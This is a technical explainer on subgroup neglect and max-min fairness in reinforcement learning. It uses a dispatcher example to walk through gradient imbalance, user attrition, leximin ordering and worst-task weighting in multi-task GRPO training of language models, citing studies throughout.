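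Liu and colleagues found a more striking failure when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The untrained model used the correct format 4.74% of the time. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 76.33%, and their own method raised it to 80.66%. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation ended at 0%, although its correctness reward rose about as much as with their method. This may be because the answers in some rollout sets differ only in format, so their total rewards vary little and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the format signal. Without that division, prompts on which correctness varies would outweigh those sets.

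Even with rewards on the same scale, tasks can have gradients of very different sizes. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models with GRPO on several tasks at once, sampling each task equally often. With Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics problems, but programming improved the least or close to it. In a second mix, the squared gradient norm for easy arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics (a gradient up to 5.7 times as long), but the arithmetic reward hardly rose after the early part of training.

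When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons (from 69.67% to 66.00% in the worst), which suggests that larger gradients don't mark the tasks with most to gain. The size of the advantages, the level of reward and the length of the prompts and answers didn't explain the differences in gradient size between tasks. Wu and colleagues left corrections to future work, so their results establish the imbalance but not how much the neglected tasks would gain without it.

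### Subgroups that are learned early

Subgroups that share a network can also interfere with one another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this for an agent that meets one of two situations and chooses between two actions, with a different action correct in each situation. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities that the agent acts correctly in the first and second situations. The policy has one parameter for each situation and one shared parameter. Increasing the shared parameter makes the first action more likely in both situations. J₁ and J₂ can both reach 1, so a perfect learner would neglect neither situation.

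Write x₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and x₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). If the agent follows the gradient of J₁ + J₂ in very small steps, the returns change at these rates:

dJ₁/dt = 2x₁² − x₁x₂

dJ₂/dt = 2x₂² − x₁x₂

The second term in each line comes from the shared parameter. At J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, x₁ is 0.25 and x₂ is 0.09, so J₁ rises at a rate of 0.1025 while J₂ falls at a rate of 0.0063. Improving the situation that started ahead makes the other one worse.

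When J₁ gets close to 1, x₁ shrinks towards zero and J₂ can start to rise, but only slowly, because x₂ contains the factor J₂. At J₂ = 0.05 it rises at 0.0045, compared with 0.125 at J₂ = 0.5. The agent learns from its own successes, and it has few of them where it usually acts wrongly. Supervised learning on the correct actions removes the factor J₂, and at the starting point above, J₂ would then rise at 0.117 instead of falling.

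Schaul and colleagues found that an agent facing eight situations learned the last few one at a time, each after a plateau exponentially longer than the one before. Given unlimited training, the agent would eventually learn them all. In practice, the training budget runs out before the agent improves on the last subgroup. Their evidence comes from small problems, and they note that some agents trained on many tasks have no visible plateaus.

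### Losing the data

The dispatcher has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because its policy decides where the crew goes. If D places 20 calls a day, the crew answers 14 of them on time under Even and 2 under Drop. The agent therefore needs about 7 days under Even, and 50 days under Drop, to collect a hundred successful trips to D.

The agent may therefore keep neglecting D even after neglect stops giving the highest mean. Suppose a new road opens, so that the crew could answer 70% of D's calls on time and still manage 95% elsewhere. Serving D would then raise the mean to 0.8875. An agent that follows Drop rarely drives to D, so it may take a long time to discover this.

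Schaul and colleagues suggest mixing other behaviour into the agent's own. If 10% of its actions are random, for example, it still collects some data on its weakest subgroup. They also warn about training schedules that favour recently improved tasks, because these send even more data to subgroups that are already doing well. For language models, the extreme case is a prompt on which every sampled answer fails, which gives GRPO no gradient. A method called Multi-Task GRPO tries to address this problem.

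### Users who leave

People whom a system serves badly may stop using it. Suppose D starts with 25% of the calls, the crew follows Drop, and enough of D's residents stop calling that its share falls to 10%. The population-weighted mean rises from 0.7375 to 0.865, although the policy hasn't changed and D's remaining callers get the same poor service. Drop's lead over Even also grows, so retraining favors Drop more strongly.

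Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this loop for supervised learning. In each round, a developer trains a model on the current users' data, and each subgroup k experiences an average loss R_k. A fraction ν(R_k) of its users stay, and this fraction falls as the loss rises. Then b_k new users arrive:

users_k(next round) = users_k · ν(R_k) + b_k

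If the dispatcher's on-time share is used as the fraction of callers who stay, the model predicts that D's share of the calls will collapse quickly. Suppose D starts with 30% of the calls, so that Lean has the highest population-weighted mean, and every district gains the same number of new callers each round. Under Lean, D's share settles at 12%. Retraining on those shares produces Drop, and D's share then settles at 2%.

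Perfect equality at the start may not prevent this. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, half the users have the value −1 and half have +1. The model picks one number θ for everyone, and a user's loss is the squared distance from θ to their own value. Ordinary training picks the average, θ = 0, which treats both halves equally. If the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss), this equality is unstable. If one half drifts up to 51% of the users, θ moves slightly towards that half's value, its users leave a little less often, and it makes up 51.1% in the next round. The lead grows by about a tenth each round, and the model ends up serving only one half. Hashimoto and colleagues show more generally that equality is unstable when a small change in the mix of users alters the subgroups' losses enough and users are sensitive enough to loss.

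Their remedy doesn't need to know who belongs to which subgroup. It is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case over a range of possible user populations instead of the observed one. The range contains every distribution within a certain chi-square distance of the data, and Hashimoto and colleagues set the distance from a lower bound α_min on the smallest subgroup's share. The worst-case loss over this range is then at least as high as any subgroup's loss, so reducing it limits them all. In practice, the developer chooses a threshold η and minimises the average of

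(max(loss − η, 0))²

Examples with losses below η don't count, and the squaring gives the largest losses the most weight.

In a simulation with two clusters of 1,000 users each, ordinary training started with similar accuracy for both, but in most runs one cluster shrank and rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept accuracy at about 80%, and even a minority of only 1% of users still got 75% accuracy.

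In the second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple text-completion models on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. A thousand workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets with the help of one model, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two user populations would change over time. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the majority.

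The study supports the claim that robust training makes models more useful for minority text, but the feedback loop was only simulated. Nobody left a service, and the workers typed tweets in a dialect that the researchers assigned to them. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using their method for decisions such as loans or admissions, because the high-loss users it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

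*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) simulated a classifier that accepts or rejects people from two groups, for instance for a loan. Its decisions change the share of qualified people in each group. In one environment, accepting more people raised the immediate reward but lowered qualification rates later.

In Yin and colleagues' simulation, classifiers that optimised only the current round drove the two groups' qualification rates apart, even one that minimised the worse-off group's loss each round. Reinforcement-learning agents that planned over the whole episode gave up some immediate reward, and both groups ended with high qualification rates. This qualifies the case for Hashimoto and colleagues' approach, which also optimises one round at a time. However, the simulated classifier knew everyone's group, and people changed their qualifications instead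 of leaving. Yin and colleagues also chose the rules for how the simulated population responds, and they acknowledge that only deployment could validate such a policy, which would raise ethical problems.

### What a training record shows

Plotting one curve for each subgroup shows neglect that can't be seen in the mean. As the dispatcher moves from Even to Drop, the mean rises slightly while D's curve falls, and the gap between the best and worst districts grows from 0 to 0.85.

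Liu and colleagues published curves of this kind for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They rewarded it for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was nearly at its maximum after about 100 steps, and the correctness reward fell as the length reward rose. The correctness reward then recovered with GRPO but declined again after about 400 steps, whereas with their own method it recovered further and kept rising.

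The test results help to separate neglect that the objective favours from neglect caused by the way the model learns. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the untrained model solved 29.8% and kept only 8.5% of its answers within the limit. After GRPO the figures were 23.1% and 89.2%, so the sum of the two rewards rose sharply while correctness fell. Liu and colleagues' method did better on both measures, reaching 29.4% and 93.5%. At least part of the correctness lost under GRPO therefore came from the way the model learned, not from an unavoidable trade-off between the two rewards.

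When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length with a larger model, the share of overlong AIME answers hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With their method, accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

If D's curve stalls while other subgroups improve and picks up after they level off, Schaul and colleagues would suspect interference in the shared network. To check, they suggest training a separate network for each subgroup on the same fixed data. This test works best when the subgroups share only the network. If they also share a crew, a dispatcher trained only for D would do well simply by taking the crew away from A, B and C, even if there had been no interference. It also helps to look at individual runs, because averaging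 smooths out plateaus that occur at different times.

The log should also include each subgroup's share of the data. If the weighted mean rises only because callers in D have given up, recalculating it with fixed weights shows that no district's service has improved.

Even a subgroup's own average reward can stay high when there is a problem. In Liu and colleagues' GRPO run, the longest answer in each batch began to grow sharply after about 400 steps, but the average length reward stayed almost perfect.

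### Noisy estimates

Success-rate curves for small subgroups are noisy. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its episodes, an estimate of p from n independent episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 25 episodes and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.10, so an estimate of 0.35 or 0.65 isn't unusual. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.14, so a fall of 0.10 from one checkpoint to the next is very weak evidence of decline. The designer needs 625 episodes to reduce the standard error of one estimate to 0.02.

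An evaluation that samples users in proportion to their numbers makes this worse, since a subgroup with 2% of the users gets only 20 of 1,000 episodes. Sampling every subgroup equally often avoids the problem, and the designer can still calculate the population-weighted mean afterwards.

The lowest of several estimates is also biased downwards, because it tends to come from a subgroup whose episodes went badly by chance. If every subgroup's true success rate is 0.50 and each estimate comes from 25 episodes, the lowest estimate averages about 0.40 with four subgroups, 0.35 with ten and 0.25 with a hundred. Chance also inflates the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, which averages about 0.21 with four subgroups even though their true rates are the same.

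A designer can identify the apparently worst subgroup in one set of episodes and measure it again in a fresh set. The second estimate is unbiased for that subgroup, although another subgroup may be worse. A designer who picks the checkpoint with the highest measured minimum across subgroups should also measure it again in fresh episodes, since chance probably raised its score.

### When nobody recorded the subgroups

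All of this assumes that the designer knows which subgroup each episode belongs to. Without labels, the designer can still examine the worst results, as Hashimoto and colleagues do during training. This works better when bad results come mainly from a neglected subgroup than when they come from bad luck spread over everyone.

In the dispatcher example, there are 400 calls, 100 from each district. Of these, 120 are late under Even and 105 under Drop. A designer who looks at the worst 100 calls without knowing where they came from can't tell the policies apart, because all 100 are late under both. With α_min = 0.25 and a loss of 1 for each late call, Hashimoto and colleagues' worst-case loss is also the same for both policies. It is 1, because the range of possible populations includes one made up entirely of late calls. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose for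 all-or-nothing losses like this one.

Averaging each caller's results first solves the problem in this example. If the records link calls from the same address over several months, the designer can calculate an on-time share for each address. Under Even, nearly every address has a share close to 0.70, while under Drop a quarter of the addresses are close to 0.10. The designer can then find the neglected callers without defining districts. For language models, the equivalent is to link each annotator's judgements, which also lets the designer cluster annotators by their preferences.

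High losses can also come from corrupted data or deliberate sabotage, not just from a minority. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that standard methods for dealing with outliers discard exactly the examples that their method emphasises. They leave open whether one algorithm can both protect unknown subgroups and resist bad data.

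## Maximising the return of the worst-off subgroup

The max-min objective scores a policy by its lowest subgroup return and looks for the policy with the highest score:

max_π min_g J_g(π)

In the dispatcher example, maximising the lowest subgroup return selects Even, whose lowest return is 0.70, compared with 0.50 for Lean and 0.10 for Drop. Mixing Lean or Drop into Even lowers D's return, so no mixed policy does better. However, Even's average return is 0.0375 below Drop's.

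Even gives all four districts the same return, which is typical of max-min solutions. If the agent can gradually shift effort from a better-off subgroup to the worst-off one, doing so raises the minimum until the returns are equal. Park and colleagues call this the equaliser rule, and note that it can fail when no point on the Pareto frontier has equal returns.

A designer who doesn't want equal returns can rescale them before taking the minimum. Suppose the city multiplies D's return by 1.25. The daily coin toss between Even and Lean then scores 0.75 for A, B and C and 1.25 × 0.60 = 0.75 for D, and every other policy has a lower minimum. No weighted sum of the returns could make the coin toss the only best policy.

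### Why one fixed reward is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation. Under the best policy, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest. The agent can therefore compare actions by the rewards that follow them and ignore what it has already earned.

The minimum doesn't split up like this, because the minimum of a sum is not the sum of the minimums. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent has already earned (10, 0) for two subgroups and has one action left. It can add (0, 10) or (5, 5). Judged by what is still to come, (5, 5) has the higher minimum. Over the whole episode, the first action gives (10, 10) and the second gives (15, 5), so the first is better. (They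 use a different welfare function, but the minimum ranks the actions the same way.)

Keeping a record of past rewards solves the problem for a single episode, but J_g is an average over episodes, so whether the agent should favour D today depends on how D fares on all the other days, including those that went differently by chance. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on non-linear objectives, makes the general point that maximising a utility of expected returns requires optimising the whole policy at once instead of evaluating actions one by one.

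A designer could try to find a weighted reward whose best policy is the max-min policy. For the dispatcher, any weight above 1/3 on D works, but finding that threshold required knowing the returns of all three policies. For some problems no weights guarantee this, because the max-min policy sometimes has to randomise, and an ordinary reward always has a best policy that never does.

### A linear programme and its dual

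Park and colleagues get around the Bellman equation by optimising over occupancy measures d(s, a), the expected discounted counts of each action in each state, instead of policies. Every subgroup return is then a plain weighted sum, J_g = Σ d(s, a) r_g(s, a), and the max-min problem becomes a linear programme:

maximise c

subject to

- Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r_g(s, a) ≥ c for every subgroup g
- Σ_a d(s′, a) = μ₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) for every state s′
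- d(s, a) ≥ 0

The first constraint keeps c from exceeding the lowest subgroup return. The second requires the visits to a state s′ to equal the chance of starting there, μ₀(s′), plus the discounted arrivals, where P gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The solution d gives the policy π(a | s) = d(s, a)/Σ_{a′} d(s, a′).

Solving it directly requires knowing P and every reward in advance, which a learning agent usually doesn't. Its dual is more useful. Attach a weight w_g ≥ 0 to each subgroup's constraint, as a penalty for violating it. The objective becomes

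c + Σ_g w_g (J_g − c) = c(1 − Σ_g w_g) + Σ_g w_g J_g

Since c can be any number, this has a finite maximum only if the weights add up to 1. The term in c then disappears and leaves an ordinary weighted return. Treating the bookkeeping constraints in the same way, with a multiplier v(s) for each state, gives the dual:

minimise Σ_s μ₀(s) v(s) over w and v

subject to v(s) ≥ Σ_g w_g r_g(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a

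For fixed weights, this is the standard linear programme for ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward Σ w_g r_g, and the smallest v that satisfies it is the Bellman value of each state. So the dual searches for the weights under which the best achievable weighted return is lowest:

min_w max_π Σ_g w_g J_g(π)

A weighted average is never below its smallest term, so for any weights, the best weighted return is a ceiling on what the agent can guarantee to every subgroup. The weights that make the agent's best score as low as possible therefore give the tightest ceiling. With equal weights, the best score is Drop's mean of 0.7375, so no policy can give all four districts more than that. A weight of 0.30 on D lowers the ceiling to 0.71, and any weight of 1/3 or more lowers it to 0.70, which Even attains. The lowest ceiling always equals the max-min value, by linear programming duality.

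Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, treat this problem as a game between a learner that chooses the policy and an adversary that chooses the weights. They point out that the usual theorem on such games doesn't apply directly, because the returns aren't concave functions of the action probabilities. The returns are linear in the occupancy measures, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, so working with these measures avoids the difficulty. These frequencies are also useful when an agent must learn from a fixed dataset. *FairDICE* (2025) learns weights from such data for concave welfare functions and, in small problems, computes the policy from the frequencies.

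### Moving weight to the lagging subgroup

Park and colleagues prove that the best weighted return is a convex function of the weights, so small downhill steps can't get stuck in a false minimum. Where the best policy is unique, the slope in the direction of w_g is that policy's J_g. Going downhill therefore means taking weight from subgroups with high returns and giving it to those with low ones, which suggests a simple loop:

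1. Train the policy on the weighted reward.
2. Estimate every subgroup return.
3. Lower each weight by an amount that grows with the subgroup's return, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

For example, start the dispatcher with equal weights and, after each round of training, multiply each weight by e^(−0.1·J_g) before rescaling.

| Weight updates so far | Weight on D | Best policy | D's return |
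| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.250 | Drop | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.283 | Lean | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.334 | Even | 0.70 |

Under Even, all the returns are equal, so the weights stop changing. The loop reaches a suitable weight for D without anyone calculating the threshold.

### The one-state example

The dispatcher is an easy case because Even is the only optimal policy once D's weight exceeds 1/3. The earlier one-state example with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) is harder. Park and colleagues take it from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014).

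There, an even mix of the first two actions gives each subgroup 1.5 per step, against 1 for the best single action. No policy does better than the even mix. If the agent takes the third action with probability p₃, the subgroups' average rewards add up to 3 − p₃, so the lower of them is at most 1.5. (An agent with a memory could also reach about 1.5 without randomising, by alternating.)

In the dual, with weight w on the first subgroup, the three actions earn 3w, 3(1 − w) and 1. The largest of these is lowest at w = 0.5, where it equals 1.5, so the dual gives the right value. But training an agent on the reward with this weight may not produce the right policy, because the first two actions tie and the agent may settle on the first, which gives the second subgroup nothing. Changing the weight slightly doesn't help, since only the first action is best at w = 0.51 and only the second is best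 at w = 0.49.

In the loop, this appears as endless cycling. The agent takes the first action, so weight moves to the second subgroup until the agent switches to the second action, and then the weight moves back. The worst-off subgroup's return is 0 at every checkpoint, although the agent takes each action about half the time over the course of training. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the same behaviour in two-player zero-sum games whose only equilibrium is mixed. Play circles the equilibrium while its average converges, so reporting the final checkpoint is a methodological error.

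One solution is to keep the checkpoints and draw one at random for each episode, as in Eaton and colleagues' mixture policy. This gives the right expected returns, but has the usual drawback of randomising only once per episode.

### How entropy recovers the mixed policy

Park and colleagues instead change the objective so that the agent randomises between equally good actions. They add α times the policy's entropy, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and highest when it takes all actions equally often. For given weights, the best policy is now unique and takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the weighted return that follows the action, including later entropy bonuses.

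In the one-state example, the best weights are still 0.5 each, and the first two actions each get probability

1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α)))

With α = 0.1, this probability is 0.498, and each subgroup receives 1.498 per step. With α = 1, it is 0.384, and each receives 1.384, because the agent takes the (1, 1) action 23% of the time. As α approaches zero, the policy approaches an even split between the other two actions.

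With a smaller α, the entropy bonus lets the agent get closer to the exact solution, but the agent has to find the weights more precisely. If the weights are slightly wrong, at 0.51 and 0.49, the lower return drops from 1.498 to 1.06 with α = 0.1, but only from 1.384 to 1.35 with α = 1.

Park and colleagues find the weights on the subgroups' rewards by trial. At each step, their algorithm makes 20 copies of the network that estimates returns, trains each briefly with slightly different weights, and fits a line to the results to estimate how they change with the weights. This takes a lot of computation. In a simulated traffic-signal task, the worst-served road did better with this method than with training on the average reward.

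Byeon and colleagues replace them with a formula. They add an entropy term for the weights as well, with its own strength τ_w, and update the weights after every policy update:

new w_g ∝ w_g^β · exp(−(1 − β)J_g/τ_w)

The constant β, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the weights change. For a four-road junction, this cut training time from 346 minutes to 111 and the number of parameters from 274,084 to 13,704.

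The extra term also makes the weights more equal, which lowers the worst-off subgroup's return. For the dispatcher with τ_w = 0.1 and almost no entropy bonus for the policy, the process would settle with a weight of 1/3 on D and a policy that follows Lean on 13.5% of days. D would get 0.673 instead of 0.70. This loss shrinks as τ_w decreases.

For small problems, where the agent can store a separate value for every state and action, Byeon and colleagues prove that the policy and the weights themselves converge, and not just their averages. But their theorem requires a very large τ_w. For K subgroups, |A| actions, rewards of size at most r and a policy entropy bonus of strength τ, it must be at least

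12K(r + τ log|A|)² / (τ(1 − γ)⁴)

With two subgroups, two actions, r = 1, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, this is about 2.7 million, while no return can exceed 10. The weights would then stay nearly equal, and the agent would in effect train on the mean. The theorem is therefore of little use for the settings a designer would want, where the evidence for the method comes from experiments. In randomly generated problems with two states, the new algorithm steadily approached the max-min value, leaving a gap set by the regularisation, while Park and colleagues' algorithm oscillated.

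### Putting the minimum inside the expectation

Several methods optimise an objective that resembles max-min but takes the minimum across subgroups in each episode, or even each step, and then averages it. By Jensen's inequality, the expected minimum is never above the minimum of the expected returns, and it can be lower because different subgroups can do worst in different episodes. Suppose each district places 20 calls a day and each call has an independent 70% chance of an on-time answer under Even. The lowest expected return is 0.70, but the worst-served district on a given day averages only about 0.59.

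In the one-state example, the best policy depends on the criterion. If the agent takes the minimum at every step, the actions score 0, 0 and 1, so it should always choose (1, 1). The even mix scores zero. The same is true when an episode lasts one step.

Over longer episodes, (1, 1) loses its advantage. In two steps, taking the first action and then the second earns (3, 3), while taking the third action twice earns (2, 2). An agent that chooses randomly between the first two actions at each step can't ensure that it takes each once, so its expected minimum over two steps is only 1.5. Over more steps, it tends to take the two actions in more equal proportions, and from six steps on its expected minimum is higher than that of always choosing (1, 1). Over 100 steps, it is about 138, compared with 100.

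For people like Hayes and colleagues' commuter, whose good days make up for bad ones, maximising the per-step or per-episode minimum reduces service to provide consistency they don't need. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends scoring each step separately when a particular combination of rewards is dangerous at the moment it occurs.

One technical advantage of the per-episode minimum is that the designer can turn it into an ordinary reward. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for welfare functions of a whole episode's return by adding the rewards earned so far to the state. For the minimum, the reward at each step can then be the latest increase in the running minimum, and these increases add up to the final minimum. However, this reward is sparse. If all four districts have had three on-time answers today, the agent earns nothing for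 a fourth in A until B, C and D have also had a fourth.

Park and colleagues had a similar problem with an agent that had to collect objects in a four-room maze. The maze contained one object of one type and three of another, and the agent had time to collect them all.

| Training objective | Type 1 (of 1) | Type 2 (of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum of expected returns | 0.96 | 2.88 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 2.56 |
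| Expected minimum | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Park and colleagues attribute the poor result for the expected minimum to its learning rule, whose estimates stay at zero until the agent happens to collect both types. Training on the mean also did worse than the max-min method on both types. Because the two types didn't conflict, its worse result was a failure of learning and doesn't show that the mean favours neglect.

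### Teams judged by their weakest member

Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2022), in *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member*, tested a reward of this kind on teams. Four agents collected food in a room and could hand it to one another. Every member then received the same score, which was either the average, the smallest or the largest amount of food collected.

In one set of experiments, the agents evolved over 50,000 generations in a room of 16 × 16 tiles, with 100 time steps to forage. Some teams were four clones, and others were four agents drawn from the population. In another set, the agents learned by reinforcement over 10,000 episodes of 50 steps in an 8 × 8 room. Either one policy controlled all four agents, choosing among 256 joint moves, or each agent had its own policy. Schossau and colleagues repeated each experiment 40 times.

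Scoring teams by their weakest member produced the most equal shares of food in both settings, and scoring them by their strongest produced the least equal. In teams of clones and in teams under a single policy, totals did not differ significantly between weakest-member and average scoring. The 2025 journal version, *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, adds a second task in which agents cross an intersection, and weakest-member scoring again made payoffs more equal.

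This is good evidence that the weakest-member score equalises results, but weaker evidence that it does so without reducing the total. A non-significant difference over 40 runs doesn't rule out a small loss. More importantly, an agent that has collected too much food can hand some over without losing any in the transfer, so equal shares need not reduce the total, whereas the dispatcher's crew can't give A's on-time answers to D. The journal abstract also claims that these agents did better than selfish ones, but the main experiments include no condition in which each agent is rewarded for its own food.

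### A subgroup that no policy can help

The main objection to max-min is that it can lead the agent to put all its effort into one subgroup with poor prospects. Suppose a flood cuts the road to D and makes Even and Lean impossible. The crew can still follow Drop or camp in D all day.

| Policy | A, B and C (each) | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Camp | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Max-min selects Camp, under which D gains 0.02 and the other districts lose 2.40 in total. Siddique and colleagues object more generally that maximising the minimum often gives inefficient solutions.

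A possible reply is to measure each subgroup's return against the most it could achieve. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a paper on supervised learning, expresses each group's gain over a starting point as a fraction of the largest gain it could have had, and maximises the lowest fraction. This corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in bargaining theory. With zero as the starting point, D gets 0.10/0.12 = 83% of its possible return under Drop, while A gets only 16% of its own under Camp. The best mixture by this measure follows Camp on about 17% of days, which gives D 0.103 and the other districts 0.82.

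This handles the flood sensibly, but it also changes the answer when there is no flood. In the original example, the best possible return is 0.95 for A, B and C and 0.70 for D. Relative improvement favours following Lean on 67% of days and Even on the rest, which leaves D with 0.57 and the others with 0.77. D gets less because its best possible return is lower. If it is lower because D is far away, the city may accept the result. But if it is lower because the city never built a proper road to D, the rule gives D worse service now because the city neglected it in the past.

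### Gains to everyone else

Max-min also gives no weight to gains that leave the minimum unchanged. Suppose a volunteer crew can work only in A and B, and raises the returns under Even from 0.70 everywhere to (0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.70). The minimum is still 0.70, so max-min scores Even the same with or without the volunteers. Similarly, an agent in the maze that collected one object of each type would have reached the highest possible minimum while leaving two objects behind.

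The standard reply is the leximin ordering, which sorts each policy's returns from lowest to highest and compares the lowest ones first. If they tie, it compares the second-lowest, and so on. With the volunteers, the sorted returns are (0.70, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90). The first two tie with Even's and the third is higher, so leximin favours the volunteers. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines the ordering on expected utilities under lotteries, so it applies directly to mixed policies.

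A designer can find the leximin policy by solving several max-min problems in turn, as *Robust and fair work allocation* (2022) describes for dividing up work. The first problem gives the highest possible minimum return, 0.70. Neither C nor D can rise above 0.70 without lowering the minimum, so the designer holds both there and maximises the lower of A's and B's returns. That gives B 0.80, and a last step gives A 0.90.

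Leximin breaks ties, but in the flood example it still prefers Camp, because Camp's lowest return is 0.12 and Drop's is 0.10, and the comparison ends there. In practice leximin also needs a tolerance, because two estimated returns are almost never exactly equal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses one for a related problem, where the objectives have a fixed order of priority, such as safety before speed. For each objective in turn, it keeps every policy within a margin of the best before moving on to the next. With a margin of 0.03, leximin would keep both policies after the first comparison and then choose Drop, whose second-lowest return is 0.95, against 0.15 for Camp. Choosing the margin is a moral decision, because it determines how large a gain for the worst-off the city is prepared to ignore.

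### Learning from one subgroup at a time

The last difficulty in training is that, for a given policy, the weights that minimise the weighted return put all the weight on the worst-off subgroup. An agent trained with these weights learns only from D's reward until D overtakes another district, then only from that district's. It ignores most of its data and may undo earlier progress. When the estimates are noisy, it also spends part of its time on a subgroup that looked worst-off only by chance in the last batch. The weights can similarly concentrate on one task when developers train language models on several.

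Byeon and colleagues' gradual updates are meant to prevent this, and their comparison with a method that trains only on the current worst subgroup gives some idea of the benefit. At the four-road junction, where scores are negative waiting times, the worst road scored −1,387 with gradual updates and −1,731 with the other method. A variant of the gradual method did better still, at −1,160. It pulls the weights towards subgroups whose rewards tend to be large when the worst subgroup's are, rather than towards equality, so the agent also learns from subgroups that behave like the worst one. These scores are averages over five simulated runs, but the methods ranked in the same order in two further traffic scenarios, one with 16 subgroups.

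Keeping some weight on every subgroup speeds up learning but makes the result less accurate, as with the dispatcher's 0.673. A designer can reduce this inaccuracy by lowering τ_w towards the end of training, when the policy is already good and only the right weights remain to be found. The convergence theorem doesn't cover such a schedule, so the designer would have to check its effect on each subgroup's return.

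## Worst-task weighting in language-model training

Developers often train one language model on several tasks, such as mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, and maximise the average reward. Each task is a subgroup, and its return is the average reward on its prompts. To protect the weakest task, a developer could use the max-min loop, which keeps moving weight to whichever task has the lowest return. With GRPO, though, a task's weight can differ greatly from its influence on the model.

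### Prompts that give no gradient

Suppose the model gives eight answers to a prompt, of which two are right (a reward of 1) and six are wrong (0). After GRPO standardises the rewards across the eight answers, the right answers have an advantage of 1.62 and the wrong ones −0.54. The update makes answers like the two right ones more likely. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no gradient.

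If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a set of eight contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A prompt has a 99% chance of giving a gradient when the task's success rate is 50%, but only a 15% chance when the success rate is 2%. If a developer samples two such tasks equally often, the easier one supplies 87% of the prompts that give a gradient.

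Counting prompts is a reasonable first measure of a task's influence, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages sum to 7 for every set of eight answers that includes both right and wrong ones, regardless of how many are right. The gradients can still differ in size between tasks, as Wu and colleagues found.

A task's success rate doesn't determine how many of its prompts are useful for training. If the model always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, the success rate is 50% but no prompt gives a gradient.

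In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with 16 answers per prompt. All 16 answers were wrong for nearly 45% of prompts early in training and for about 35% by the end. Their method gives a wrong answer a lower reward the more confident the model was in it, so prompts with only wrong answers still produce a gradient. The gains were largest on the harder problems.

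DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, instead discards the sets that give no gradient and samples more prompts to fill the batch. Every prompt in the batch then gives a gradient, but in the example above, 87% of them still come from the easier task.

### Three puzzles

In *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), Ramesh, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model has to find a calculation that turns three to five given numbers into a target. In Zebra puzzles, it uses clues to work out which properties belong to which people or things. In ARC, it sees three examples of a rule that changes one string into another and has to apply the rule to a new string. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the correct format 0.1, and anything else 0.

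The model did better on Zebra than on Countdown at first, but this reversed after about 50 steps. Under DAPO, Countdown kept a large share of the batch even after its accuracy was high. The extra training improved Countdown very little, and the harder puzzles fell behind. ARC was further disadvantaged because many more of its prompts gave no gradient.

After 720 steps, plain GRPO averaged 52.0% accuracy across the three tasks but only 30.3% on its worst task. DAPO averaged 65.2%, with 52.6% on its worst task. Both methods sample the tasks equally often, with no deliberate adjustment for the weakest one.

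### Weights that collapse onto one task

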